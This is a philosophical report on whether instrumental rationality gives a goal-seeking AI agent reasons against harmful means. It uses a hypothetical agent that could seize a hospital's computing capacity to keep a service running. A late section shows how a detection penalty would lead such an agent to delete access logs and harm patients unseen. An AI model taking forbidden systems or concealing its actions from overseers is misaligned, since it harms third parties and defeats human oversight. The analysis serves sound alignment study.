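# Whether instrumental rationality gives an AI agent normative reasons against harmful means

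## The question and the concepts it needs

Instrumental rationality is taking effective means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. It is a large part of what makes an AI agent useful, because a person can give the agent an objective and have it work out and carry out the steps to achieve it. Sometimes the most effective step hurts someone. This report asks whether instrumental rationality gives the agent any reason against taking that step, or whether reasons against harm have to come from somewhere else. Philosophers debated a version of this question about people long before anyone built such an agent.

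In a hypothetical case, an operator tells an AI agent to keep an online service running through a surge in demand. The agent has found two ways to get the extra computing capacity the service needs. It can buy capacity from a supplier, which gives the service an 80% chance of staying up, or take capacity from a hospital's computers, which gives a 95% chance but harms patients. Both estimates are correct, and the agent has the information about the patients. It has no ill will toward them, but its only objective is to keep the service running.

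### Reasons that favour and reasons that move

Most people would say that there is a reason not to take the hospital's capacity, but the word "reason" has several uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action or count against it, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations that guide someone in acting. A finance minister may have a normative reason to tax sugary drinks because the tax will reduce child obesity. If she introduces the tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks, that is her motivating reason, but it does not favour the tax.

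Explaining conduct requires a further category, the explanatory reason. Othello kills Desdemona because he falsely believes she has been unfaithful. No normative reason favours the killing. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, and the fact that he believes in it explains what he does. Suppose the agent takes the hospital's capacity. If it has a motivating reason, that reason is the higher chance of success. An engineer might instead explain the action by citing the agent's training, or the fact that nobody included patients in its objective. Neither the motivating reason nor the engineer's explanation settles whether the agent had a normative reason to take the capacity.

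Most philosophers hold that normative reasons are facts, and this raises a difficulty about ignorance. In Judith Thomson's example, flipping a light switch at home will badly burn a neighbour through a coincidence nobody could foresee. Does that fact count against flipping the switch? Some philosophers say that only facts a person can know bear on what she ought to do. Others distinguish objective reasons, which depend on the facts, from subjective reasons, which depend on what the person believes. The hospital case avoids this dispute because the agent's information is accurate. An agent that did not know whose computers it was taking would raise a different problem.

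Reasons also have weight. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to. Philosophers call each of these a pro tanto reason, one that counts to some extent but can be outweighed by a stronger one. If the embarrassment matters more, the speaker ought not to tell the joke, though its being funny still counted for something. If neither reason outweighs the other, the speaker may tell it but need not. A reason is decisive, or conclusive, when it settles what someone ought to do. For example, the fact that a cake is poisoned is a conclusive reason not to serve it to guests. So finding a reason against taking the hospital's capacity does not yet show that the agent ought to leave it alone, because a weak reason might be outweighed by the extra fifteen percentage points.

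Philosophers also dispute whether there is always some reason to use a harmful means to a good end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes someone who has reason to improve his college's policies, but can do so only by killing an old don who blocks every change. Some say he has no reason at all to kill the don, and conclude that a reason for an end does not always carry over to the means. Others say he does have a reason, and that it only sounds odd to mention it because it is so vastly outweighed. On the first view, the 95% might not count in favour of the hospital plan at all.

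### Kant's starting point

Much of the later debate uses a distinction that Immanuel Kant drew in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). An imperative, in Kant's sense, expresses a requirement of reason with an "ought". It is hypothetical if it presents an action as necessary for something else that one wills or might will, and categorical if it presents the action as necessary in itself. "If you intend to go to law school, take the entrance test" is hypothetical. "If someone is drowning nearby, help" is, on its face, categorical.

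For Kant, a hypothetical imperative has little to do with whether the end is good. He writes that a physician's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's instructions for killing him with certainty are of equal worth to the extent that each serves its purpose perfectly. By that measure, the hospital plan is the better set of instructions.

Kant holds that an agent should follow such instructions because whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means within his power, so far as reason has decisive influence on him. He thinks this follows from what willing is. When an agent wills an effect as something he is to bring about, he already thinks of himself as acting to bring it about. If he fully wills to bisect a line, and knows that only drawing two arcs from its endpoints will do it, then he also wills to draw the arcs. Later writers amend this to cover the means an agent believes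 necessary, since nobody is incoherent for failing to will a means he has never heard of.

The amended version yields the means-end requirement, under which an agent that intends an end and believes a means is necessary for it must either intend that means or give up the end. The option of giving up the end comes from Kant, who notes that we can always free ourselves from a hypothetical precept by giving up the aim, whereas we can't free ourselves from a categorical imperative this way.

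The hospital case, as it stands, falls outside this requirement. The agent believes neither source of capacity is necessary, so it can intend the service's survival and buy from the supplier without violating the requirement. To favour the hospital plan, one needs a stronger principle, that a rational agent picks the more effective of the available means. If the supplier sold out, the requirement would apply, and the agent would have to intend to take the hospital's capacity or abandon the objective.

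Kant also saw that a rule can look categorical without being so. "You ought not to make a deceiving promise" may mean only that a liar who is found out loses his credit. Similarly, a rule against raiding hospitals might mean only that the operator will shut down an agent caught doing it. In that case, the rule would give an agent that could escape detection no reason to refrain.

### From imperatives to reasons

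A categorical imperative does not necessarily give everyone a categorical reason, as Philippa Foot pointed out in 1972. A rule of etiquette or a club's rule may apply to a person whether or not following it serves any of her ends, and she may still have no reason to follow it.

A hypothetical reason is one that an agent has only because an action serves something it desires or aims at. The philosopher Jonas Olson, in *In Defense of Moral Error Theory* (2011), defines a categorical reason as a reason to act regardless of whether the action would serve the agent's desires or aims, help fulfil a role the agent occupies, or comply with the rules of an activity the agent is engaged in. He includes roles and rules because people can occupy roles they have no wish to fulfil. A soldier may have no desire to obey a general and nothing to gain from it, but he still has reason, in a sense, to obey,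 since obeying superiors is part of being a soldier. In the same sense, a chess player has reason not to move the rook diagonally. These reasons do not depend on desire, but they are not categorical by Olson's definition because they depend on a role or on the rules of an activity.

An operator's usage policy might forbid the agent to enter other organisations' systems. The agent would then have a reason, in the soldier's sense, to stay out of the hospital's systems. That reason would apply only to agents under such a policy, and it would apply even if nobody at the hospital stood to be hurt. Anyone who thinks the harm itself counts against the plan, whether or not a policy forbids it, has a categorical reason in mind.

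### Hume's starting point

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argues that reason alone can never motivate an action, and that it can never oppose a passion, his word for desires and emotions, in directing the will. For Hume, we use reason either to work out relations among ideas, as in mathematics, or to discover causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes, and he uses arithmetic only to find out how much that is. Similarly, knowledge of causes and effects redirects an impulse we already have, but does not move us if we are indifferent to both the cause and the effect. Only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse, and reason alone cannot produce one, so it cannot hold back a passion. Hume concludes that reason is, and ought only to be, "the slave of the passions".

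Hume's second argument is that only what represents things can conflict with truth and reason, and a passion represents nothing. Being angry is in this respect like being thirsty, or being more than five feet tall. We can therefore call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when we choose means insufficient for our end because we have misjudged causes and effects. Even then, Hume adds, the fault lies strictly in the judgement. Where there is no such mistake, he holds, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

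On Hume's account, we could fault the judgement behind the agent's choice if its 95% figure were a miscalculation. The figure is right, so the choice is not contrary to reason. Accurately predicting the patients' injuries will not deter the agent unless it has some aversion to such injuries. Hume can also explain why a human engineer in the same position might feel that reason forbids the plan, since he holds that some passions, including benevolence, are so calm that people mistake them for conclusions of reason.

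Philosophers now use "Humean" for the view that practical rationality consists wholly in serving one's desires, but Hume probably did not hold it. If desires, intentions and actions can never be contrary to reason, as Hume claimed, then neglecting the means to one's own ends is not contrary to reason either. John Broome describes a man in a burning hotel who intends to live and knows that the open window is his only escape, yet sits singing on the sill until the flames reach him. The man has no false beliefs, so on Hume's account he is not acting contrary to reason. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, make a related point against those who accept only instrumental norms because they find objective norms mysterious. They argue that the rule that one must take the necessary means to one's ends is itself an objective norm, since it is supposed to bind people whether or not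 they want to comply.

"Rational" can mean either that an agent's attitudes and actions cohere with one another or that the agent does what it has reason to do. If a madman wants above all to start a nuclear war, and knows that pressing a certain button is necessary and sufficient for starting one, then pressing it coheres with everything else in his mind. Theories of reasons disagree about whether he has any reason to press it. Someone who says that a rational agent would take the hospital's capacity may mean "rational" in either sense. Way writes in *Instrumental Rationality* that it is natural to think that one ought to take the means to one's ends, yet one ought not to take them if they are wicked.

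### Three questions

People who ask whether the agent has a reason to spare the hospital may be asking any of three things.

They may be asking whether the harm to patients gives any reason against taking the capacity. Or they may take that for granted and ask whether it is a reason for this agent. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes a reason as a relation between a fact, an agent and a kind of action. The fact that someone has swallowed poison may be a reason for the paramedics to give an antidote, but the relation may not hold for a different agent. Perhaps the danger to patients gives the operator a reason to stop the agent and the hospital's staff a reason to lock it out, but gives the agent no reason to do anything. Finally, they may be asking whether the agent would act on the reason, which is a question about how the agent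 works.

An answer to one of these questions is easy to mistake for an answer to another. If developers train the agent until it never touches a hospital's computers, they have settled what it will do but haven't shown that it has a reason to refrain. If the agent does go ahead, that doesn't show it had no reason to refrain, since people often ignore good reasons. And even if the agent has no reason to refrain because it is only a machine with a goal, the patients' injuries still count just as much in what everyone else should do.

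Some theories deliberately connect the questions. Bernard Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if they could decide to do it by deliberating soundly from motivations they already have. On this view, an agent's existing motivations limit what reasons it can have, which is a substantive claim that needs an argument.

### The answers on offer

Olson's reductive answer is that claims about an agent's instrumental reasons describe only what would serve its desires, and that there are no categorical reasons. On this view, the harm counts against the hospital plan only in the sense that it might interfere with something the agent wants.

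On the desire-based answer, facts really do count in favour of actions, and the agent's desires explain why. In Mark Schroeder's example, the fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for Ronnie to go because he likes to dance. On this view, the harm to patients is a reason for the agent only if avoiding it serves something the agent wants. Jurjako (2026) argues in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* that a naturalistic method favours subjectivist theories of this kind.

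According to the coherence answer, instrumental rationality requires an agent's intentions and beliefs to fit together. An agent can meet this requirement by taking the means or by dropping the end, so the requirement does not determine whether harm is a reason against anything. Niko Kolodny has questioned whether we have any reason to be coherent as such.

Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard hold that some principles bind every agent because willing anything at all commits an agent to them. If the moral law is one of these principles, an agent that wills the service's survival is already bound by a requirement that can rule out harming patients to secure it.

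Objectivists such as Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon hold that we have some reasons to act that do not depend on what we want. On this view, the patients' injuries count against the plan whatever the agent's objective is.

The remaining answer is that the system in the example doesn't meet the requirements for having reasons, so it has no reasons at all, either to keep the service up or to spare the patients. This answer draws on what Watkins (2024), in *Reasons for Non-Agents*, calls the standard picture, on which there are normative reasons only for agents. The question is then whether the system is an agent in the relevant sense. Watkins rejects the standard picture, arguing that there are reasons for smoke detectors to sound when exposed to smoke and for Venus flytraps to close around their prey.

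## Olson's reduction of instrumental reasons to desires and efficient means

Jonas Olson developed his account of instrumental reasons while defending moral error theory, the view that moral claims are untrue because they imply categorical reasons, which do not exist. The theory's best-known defender, J. L. Mackie, rejects categorical reasons but keeps hypothetical ones in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). If Mackie can consistently do both, the agent in the hospital case may have a normative reason to take the hospital's capacity and no normative reason not to. Olson thinks that an error theorist can keep hypothetical reasons only by conceding that they are not normative, which would mean the agent has no normative reason to choose either plan.

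### The argument against categorical reasons

Mackie thought that moral facts would be "queer", or unlike anything else we have grounds to believe in. Olson's *Moral Error Theory* (2014) distinguishes four arguments for this and rejects three. The first of these holds that two actions cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, and that such a tight connection between moral and ordinary properties would be mysterious. Olson replies that it is mysterious only if we accept a disputed general principle of metaphysics. The second is that moral knowledge would be strange because it could not come from observation, but the same is true of much philosophical knowledge. The third is Mackie's suggestion that moral facts would have to motivate anyone who recognised them. Olson doubts that ordinary speakers think of moral facts this way, since we can easily imagine an agent that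 knows a plan is wrong and carries it out untroubled.

The argument Olson accepts is about irreducible normativity, and it has three premises:

1. If there are moral facts, then some facts count in favour of or against actions, and this relation is irreducibly normative.
2. Irreducibly normative relations of this kind are queer.
3. If moral facts imply queer relations, then moral facts are queer.

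It follows that moral facts are queer. The first premise is about what moral claims mean. Suppose someone says it is wrong to take the hospital's capacity. Olson thinks the speaker means that the patients' injuries count against taking it, regardless of what anyone wants or what rules are in force.

As for the second premise, Olson points out in *The Metaphysics of Reasons* that the facts we cite as reasons are usually ordinary. If you have a headache, that is a reason for me to offer you an aspirin. The error theorist finds nothing odd in the headache or the offer, but is puzzled by the relation between them, in which the headache counts in favour of the offer. When we say there is reason not to split an infinitive, we can explain what we mean by describing a convention of grammar. Non-naturalists hold that genuine reasons have no such explanation. They take the favouring relation to be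 irreducibly normative, a basic addition to the world that the sciences describe.

None of this shows that there are no such relations. Some non-naturalists find nothing queer about them. Others, such as David Enoch, concede that they look queer at first but argue that a theory that includes them is still the most plausible overall. Olson therefore explains why people would believe in categorical reasons even if there were none. Norms against stealing, harming and cheating build trust, which makes cooperation easier and survival more likely. People who think these norms bind them regardless of their desires are less likely to give in to short-term temptations. Most people also feel intense distress when they see others suffer, and Shaun Nichols argues this distress helps to produce the belief that harming innocents is wrong in general. An engineer's conviction that nobody should ever raid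 a hospital would then have a complete explanation that does not mention categorical reasons. Olson concludes, by Occam's razor, that we should not believe in them.

One objection is that we are more certain that torturing children for fun is wrong than we could be of any metaphysical argument. Olson answers in his 2011 chapter that the debunking explanations predict this certainty, because the beliefs are so useful to us. Another objection is that Occam's razor is itself a norm, so the error theorist relies on what he rejects. Olson replies that the razor belongs to a standard for assessing theories that many philosophers and scientists accept. A simpler theory is better by that standard, and he need not also claim that everyone has categorical reason to prefer it.

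It is less clear how much queerness contributes to Olson's argument. Evers (2016), in *Jonas Olson's Evidence for Moral Error Theory*, argues that Olson is not justified by his own standards in believing the error theory rather than non-naturalism. If non-naturalists may reasonably deny that irreducibly normative relations are queer, Olson's argument seems to rest mostly on the debunking explanations and Occam's razor. It would then support doing without categorical reasons, which is weaker than showing that there could not be any.

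Error theory also gives the agent no permission to harm the patients by taking the hospital's capacity. The theory implies that "taking it is wrong" is false, and so that taking it is not wrong, but Olson denies that this makes it permissible. Saying that an action isn't wrong usually suggests that it is permissible, because we usually speak from within some moral standard, but a speaker can cancel that suggestion. An error theorist can say that taking the capacity is neither wrong nor permissible, because no action has any moral status.

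### The reduction

Mackie assumed that hypothetical reasons survive these arguments. He wrote that when someone wants X and Y is a means to it, the reason for doing Y "lies in its causal connection with the desired end". Elsewhere he said that the reason depends on the desire, which creates it.

Jean Hampton asked what "contingent upon" could mean here. One natural answer is that a norm requires every agent to take the means to its ends, and that the norm applies to an agent once it has a desire. But this norm would apply to agents whatever their ends were, so it would supply a categorical reason, which error theorists can't accept. Bedke (2010), in *Might All Normativity Be Queer?*, raised a related difficulty. If it is puzzling how the fact that patients will suffer could count against a plan, why is it any less puzzling how the fact that a plan would satisfy a desire could count in its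 favour?

Olson thinks both questions are fair. He answers that hypothetical reasons do not involve counting in favour. The claim that an agent has a hypothetical reason to do Y can be true only if it means just that Y would, or probably would, satisfy one of the agent's desires, which is an empirical matter. If someone means more than this, Olson considers the claim false, as he does every claim about categorical reasons.

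The relation between action and desire need not be causal. If Romeo desires to embrace Juliet, embracing her itself satisfies his desire, without having to cause something else that does. Olson also allows what the agent believes to be an efficient means to count, as well as what actually is one. The two differ if the agent has miscalculated, but they are the same in the hospital case because the agent's estimates are correct.

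Olson gives two examples to show that people already use "reason" in this way. We might say that there is reason for Sleepy to have another cup of black coffee, meaning only that Sleepy wants to stay up late and would be less likely to fall asleep early if he drank it. We might also say that there was reason for Hitler to invade Britain during the Second World War, meaning only that he wanted to win the war and would have been more likely to win if he had invaded. We can say this without thinking that anything counted in favour of the invasion.

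An obvious objection is that the reduction removes the normativity of hypothetical reasons. Olson agrees that it does, and says that from an error theorist's perspective this is "just as it should be". He disagrees here with desire-based theorists such as Mark Schroeder, who think such reasons really do favour actions.

### What this means for the agent

Assuming for now that the agent's objective counts as a desire, there is hypothetical reason for the agent to take the hospital's capacity, because doing so has a 95% chance of keeping the service up. This claim is true in the same way as the claim about Hitler.

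There is also hypothetical reason for the agent to buy from the supplier, since that plan has an 80% chance of satisfying its desire. The hospital plan's higher chance, 95%, is a further empirical fact. It does not follow from Olson's formula that the agent ought to choose the hospital plan, unless "ought" merely reports the probabilities. On Olson's view, neither the plan's greater efficiency nor the patients' injuries have any authority over the agent, though people sometimes imagine that efficiency would still govern an agent without morality.

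The injuries might still give the agent a hypothetical reason to refrain. If the hospital would notice the intrusion and take the service offline, leaving the hospital alone would serve the agent's objective. The agent would also have a hypothetical reason if its developers had given it a second aim, such as avoiding injury to people. If neither condition holds, it has no hypothetical reason to refrain, and it has no categorical reason because no categorical reasons exist.

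A human engineer is in the same position. She may be horrified by the plan, and if she wants the patients to be safe, she has hypothetical reason to protect them. But someone who took her job and cared only about uptime would have no more reason to spare the patients than the AI agent has. On this view, the engineer and the agent differ in what they desire, not in their ability to detect a moral reason, since there is no such reason to detect.

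For Olson, the injuries also do not give the agent's operator, or anyone else involved, a categorical reason to stop it. The operator, the hospital's staff and the patients have only hypothetical reasons to do so. In practice they will generally have many such reasons, because they want the patients to live, but those reasons depend entirely on what they want.

### Reasons from rules and roles

Olson accepts one other kind of reason, the kind that a soldier has to obey a general or a chess player has not to move the rook diagonally. He distinguishes immanent norms, whose force depends on an agent's activity or role, from transcendent norms, which would give an agent reasons regardless. Football players have reason not to pass back to their own goalkeeper when under pressure, because such passes tend to give the other side chances to score. Olson finds immanent norms unproblematic because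 we can explain what they are without normative notions. The pass, for example, is bad play by the standards people made for football.

An AI agent with a job can have role-based reasons that its objective does not mention. Whether these include a reason against harm depends on what people have put into the role. A nurse's role includes not injuring patients. The role of keeping a service online may include nothing about third parties, in which case it gives the agent no reason to avoid harming them. A role can even require harm. Richard Joyce, another error theorist, uses the example of gladiatorial combat, whose rules tell the participants how to fight one another. An agent with the job of disrupting hospitals would have role-based reasons to disrupt them, in the same sense that the nurse has reason not to injure patients.

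Roles can also conflict. Suppose the operator has told the agent to keep the service up by any available means, while the developer's policy forbids intrusions. Taking the capacity is then correct by the operator's standard and incorrect by the developer's. If we ask which standard the agent really ought to follow, a third rule might rank the developer's policy above the operator's instruction, but that answer is correct only by the third rule. Olson cannot say that anything beyond such rules favours one answer over the other, because anything that did would be a transcendent norm.

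People can give an agent a reason against harmful means by writing one into its role. Such a reason means that the action would be incorrect by a certain standard. It doesn't show that the standard has any merit, and it doesn't apply to an agent outside the role.

### Whether means-end reasons can stay normative

Many people will find it hard to believe that nothing ever counts in favour of taking the means to one's ends. They might prefer Mackie's view that hypothetical reasons are real and only categorical ones are illusory. Bedke's argument is meant to rule out that view.

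Bedke holds that a reason consists of a fact, an agent, an action, circumstances, and the relation of counting in favour that links them. Suppose that Pam has a moral reason to pay her taxes because they help fund public schools, and that Jim, whose bones are fragile, has a prudential reason to jog because jogging strengthens bones. The schools, bones, taxes and jogging are all ordinary, so if anything about Pam's moral reason is queer, it must be the relation of counting in favour, which Jim's reason also includes. Bedke compares a philosopher who objects only to moral reasons to someone who denies that there are witches but makes an exception for witches who can cast spells only on themselves, even though an objection to spell-casting applies no matter whom the spell affects.

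Jaquet (2023), in *Prudential Parity Objections to the Moral Error Theory*, defends the combination against this argument by denying that a queer whole must have a queer part. Causation, future events and past events are not odd, but it would be very odd for a future event to cause a past one. Similarly, counting in favour may be objectionable only when the fact that does the favouring is not connected to the agent's desires.

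Jaquet also takes a positive case from Joyce. Conventions aside, a person has a reason to do something if and only if an idealised version of herself, fully informed and deliberating flawlessly, would advise her to do it. This counterpart's advice depends on the actual person's desires. It would be odd for the person to reply "so what?" to that advice, whereas the same reply makes sense when she hears that an impartial observer would recommend something.

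If Jaquet is right, the hospital case looks worse than it does on Olson's view. An idealised version of the agent would still care only about the service, so it would recommend the hospital plan. The agent would then have a genuine normative reason to take the capacity and none to refrain. But the argument depends on what flawless deliberation includes. An objectivist will dispute Joyce's claim that the advice must follow the agent's desires, and will say that an agent who deliberated flawlessly would see that the patients' injuries count against the plan, whatever it wanted.

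The philosopher Brendan Cline objects that error theorists like Joyce never explain how desires get their normative force. Jaquet replies that error theorists do argue that reasons depend on desires, and that they can accept this dependence as a brute fact if it can't be explained further. This reply is consistent, but an objectivist could then posit a brute normative fact about harm too.

Olson avoids the dispute by agreeing that we must accept or reject the two kinds of reason together, and rejecting both. But he then seems unable to say what is wrong with someone who is practically irrational. *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2023) illustrates this with a student who wants to pass tomorrow's logic exam but also wants to watch television tonight, and who doesn't read the logic book. If her reason to read it consists only in her desire to pass and the fact that reading would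 help, there are three possible explanations: she doesn't really want to pass, she wants something else more, or she hasn't realized that reading would help. The first two are facts about her desires, and the third is a gap in her beliefs. None of them is a failure of practical rationality, yet we ordinarily think that people sometimes fail in that way.

The same problem arises for the AI agent. If it wants only to keep the service up, has both estimates, and buys from the supplier anyway, many people would say that it has made a mistake. Olson can say that it chose the plan less likely to satisfy its desire, but this only redescribes what it did. Christine Korsgaard raises a related worry in defence of the Kantian view that following the instrumental principle is part of willing an end.

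Elsewhere, Olson treats logical rules as immanent norms of correct reasoning, and he could reply that "take the most effective means" is a norm of the same kind. An agent that bought from the supplier would then be reasoning incorrectly by that rule, much as a chess player can move incorrectly. This reply will not satisfy those who think irrationality is a more serious fault than breaking the rules of a game. The objection does not refute Olson, who has already said that we must give up normativity, but it shows that the loss extends well beyond morality.

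### Finlay's denial that moral claims need categorical reasons

The dispute so far has rested on the assumption that moral claims imply categorical reasons. Stephen Finlay (2008) accepts that there are no such reasons but denies that moral claims imply them. In *The Error in the Error Theory*, he argues that moral claims are relational, meaning that they concern what would serve certain ends or meet certain standards, even when speakers leave these unstated. On his account, a fact is a reason for an action relative to an end if it explains why the action would be conducive to that end.

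Relative to the end of keeping patients safe, there is a reason against taking the hospital's capacity, even if the agent has no interest in their safety. We can therefore truthfully say that the agent ought not to take the capacity. But whether the reason *matters* to the agent depends on what the agent cares about. Finlay makes the same point about the murderer Charles Manson. We can agree that Manson's crimes were profoundly wrong without supposing that their wrongness had any rational authority for him, just as we can call an apple bad without supposing that its badness has authority for the apple.

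Finlay supports his reading with an analogy. For most of history people assumed that motion was absolute, but we now know that things move only relative to a frame of reference. Suppose an ancient sailor saw one ship at anchor and another adrift, and said that only the second had moved. It would be absurd to call his statement false because he had the wrong theory of motion. Finlay thinks people who believe in absolute moral authority may likewise misunderstand what they are saying, while most of what they say is true.

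Olson's main evidence to the contrary is that people argue about morality with opponents who do not share their fundamental values. If each side were only reporting what would serve its own ends, they would have nothing to disagree about. Finlay answers that such arguments are rarer than they seem, because most moral discussion is between people who share basic values. Opponents of abortion, for instance, try to persuade others that a fetus is an innocent person because they assume that everyone already thinks it wrong to kill innocent people. When a speaker does address someone with different fundamental values, Finlay argues, leaving the end unstated is a way of demanding that the listener adopt it.

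Olson thinks that fundamental disagreement is common, and cites disputes between socialists and neoliberals and between ethical vegetarians and people who think humans especially valuable because they are human. He also points to an awkward contrast between moral claims and ordinary advice. A rugby captain need not say "in order to win" before telling the team what to do, because everyone knows the aim. It would be very strange for the captain to say "irrespective of the aim to win, play it this way", but it is not strange to tell someone not to torture animals irrespective of his aims.

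Olson's strongest objection concerns fundamental moral principles. Utilitarians hold that an action is right if and only if it produces at least as great a balance of happiness over unhappiness as any alternative. They do not mean that this principle is correct relative to some deeper end, since they think there is none. Finlay tentatively suggested that such claims are relative to themselves. But then someone whose most basic moral belief is that one ought not to harm innocent people is saying only that, in order not to harm innocent people, one ought not to harm them. This is trivially true, and so is every rival principle read the same way. Nobody could then hold a mistaken fundamental principle, and people who defended rival principles would not be contradicting each other. Olson thinks it is less plausible that ordinary speakers are this confused than that they make one mistake about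 what exists.

Finlay could reply that when people wonder which moral standard is correct, they may be wondering which one best fits their deepest values, and that this question has no trivial answer. Evers argues that Olson is not justified in preferring error theory to views like Finlay's, on which the context fixes the standard. This question about what people mean remains open, but it matters less than one might expect for the agent's own reasons. Finlay and Olson disagree about whether "the agent ought not to take the capacity" is true, but they agree that no reason has authority over an agent regardless of what the agent cares about.

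### The parallel with reasons for belief

The agent believes that the hospital plan has a 95% chance of success because its evidence indicates this. We would ordinarily say that the evidence gives it a reason to believe this, whether or not it wants to. If reasons for belief are categorical in this way, there are categorical reasons, and error theorists can no longer reject moral reasons simply for being categorical. Terence Cuneo is the best-known proponent of this argument. Another version begins from knowledge. Anyone who believes that there is thought knows that there is, and if knowledge requires reasons for belief, such reasons exist.

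In his 2011 chapter, Olson replies with the case of someone who believes that p, and that if p then q. She has reason to believe q or to give up one of her other beliefs, but for Olson this means only that doing so is correct according to a rule of logic. In his 2014 book, he distinguishes evidence from reasons for belief. Evidence for a claim is a fact that reliably indicates that the claim is true, and reliable indication is not normative. An agent that aims to have true beliefs also has hypothetical reason to follow its evidence. Olson also answers the complaint that error theorists give us reasons to believe that there are no reasons. He says they argue only that their theory is true, and need not claim that anyone has reason to believe it.

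*The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* describes a case in which reliable indication seems insufficient for having a good reason for a belief. Some friends at a party ask a Ouija board ordinary questions, and it gets many of them wrong. Then they ask it for lottery numbers. Suppose that, unknown to them, the board has a magical connection to the correct numbers. If someone bought a ticket with those numbers and believed it would win, the belief would come from a reliable source but would still be irrational.

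In 2018 Olson proposed that epistemic normativity reduces to the function of belief, which is to help us navigate and explain the world by carrying largely correct information. But David Copp gives a similar account of morality, arguing that moral norms help people cope with the problems of living together. If having a function is enough to make claims about reasons for belief true, it may also be enough to make moral claims true, and then error theory is false.

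Olson can respond that moral claims purport to do more than describe what serves a function, since they imply irreducibly normative reasons. Murphy (2020) argues in *Why Epistemic Reductionism Won't Save the Moral Error Theorist* that Olson's grounds for saying this about moral claims also apply to claims about belief. We criticise people for ignoring their evidence without asking whether they want to know the truth, just as we condemn cruelty without asking what the cruel person wants. This is a serious problem for Olson, because he needs the two cases to differ and there is no obvious difference in how people talk about them.

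Olson could give up the difference and say that nobody has irreducibly normative reasons for belief either. An agent that disregarded its evidence about the patients would then be in the same position as one that disregarded their injuries. Bart Streumer thinks that Olson should say this, but argues in *Why Jonas Olson Cannot Believe the Error Theory Either* (2016) that nobody can believe the resulting theory. Anyone who understood the theory would see that it leaves no reason to believe it, and Streumer holds that we cannot believe something while thinking that there is no reason to. That last step is doubtful, because a student whose professor convinces her that none of her beliefs is justified will probably go on believing that she has hands. Streumer still defends the theory, and thinks that we find it so unacceptable because we cannot believe it.

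## How a pure means-end agent weighs a harmful means

Economists and AI researchers often model an efficient goal-seeker as an expected-utility maximiser. Each possible outcome has a numerical utility, and the agent picks the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. In the hospital case, suppose that keeping the service up is worth 100 to the agent and losing it is worth 0. Buying from the supplier has an 80% chance of success, so it scores 80. Taking the hospital's capacity scores 95, so the agent takes it.

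This sum doesn't include the patients' injuries. The agent knows about them, but they affect its choice only if they change the probability of keeping the service up. Expected utility theory allows this because it requires only that an agent's preferences be consistent with one another. An agent that gained 50 points from injuring patients would meet that requirement equally well. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't specify which preferences are normatively acceptable.

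### Adding a cost or a penalty

Now suppose the agent subtracts a penalty, w, whenever its plan hurts patients. If taking the hospital's capacity is certain to hurt them, that plan scores 95 − w, and the agent chooses it only if w is below 15.

The threshold of 15 is what the agent gains by choosing the hospital plan, which raises the chance of success by 15 percentage points when success is worth 100 points. It does not measure how bad the injuries are. If success were worth 1,000, the threshold would be 150. If the supplier's chance rose to 95%, any harm penalty above zero would protect the patients. If the supplier sold out and the only alternative was to let the service fail, the threshold would be 95. So an agent with a harm penalty of 20 spares the patients on an ordinary day but harms them when the supplier's chance drops to 70%, because the hospital plan is then worth 25 points more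 before the penalty. The agent still has a pro tanto reason against the plan then, but the gain outweighs it. If a developer sets w to zero, the agent loses even that reason, although the plan hurts the patients just as badly.

Suppose instead that the agent has no penalty for harm but loses 200 points if the hospital catches it taking the capacity, whether or not the service stays up. If the probability of being caught is c, the plan's expected score is 95 − 200c, so the agent takes the capacity only if c is below 7.5%.

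The reason against the plan now comes from detection. The penalty would count just as much against the plan if the hospital's computers were idle and taking them would hurt nobody, and it would not count at all if the plan would kill everyone on a ward without leaving a trace. The penalty also gives the agent an incentive to conceal what it does. At a 10% chance of detection the plan scores 75, and the agent buys from the supplier. If it can cut the chance to 5% by deleting the access logs, the plan scores 85, so the agent will delete them and take the capacity as long as the deletion lowers its score by less than 5 points. Penalizing the injuries instead creates no such incentive, provided the agent's score depends on the injuries and not on somebody's record of them.

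Detection can matter even without an added penalty. If the hospital would respond to the intrusion by taking the service offline, the plan's chance of success is 95% multiplied by the chance of escaping notice. The agent then prefers the supplier once the chance of detection is above about 15.8%. This reason comes from the agent's original objective, and it disappears if the hospital cannot retaliate.

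### What happens to values an objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows why an agent whose objective omits patients may still harm them. In the paper's model, a person cares about several features of the world and gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. The person is better off with more of any feature, but the features compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum below which it cannot fall. The robot keeps changing the world to raise its objective, either until it reaches the highest possible value or without limit.

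Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every feature the objective omits ends up at its minimum. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a feature the objective includes, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled. This happens even if the objective doesn't reward lowering the omitted feature. In the hospital case, the resource is computing capacity, and every processor that monitors a patient could be running the service instead.

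The minimum might be tolerable, but the second theorem gives the conditions under which reaching it is a disaster. If an omitted feature can fall far enough, complete optimisation leaves the person at or below any chosen level of utility, however low. This holds for every incomplete objective of this kind exactly when the feasible states above any given level of utility form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The condition tends to hold when each further unit of a feature is worth less and less relative to the resources it uses.

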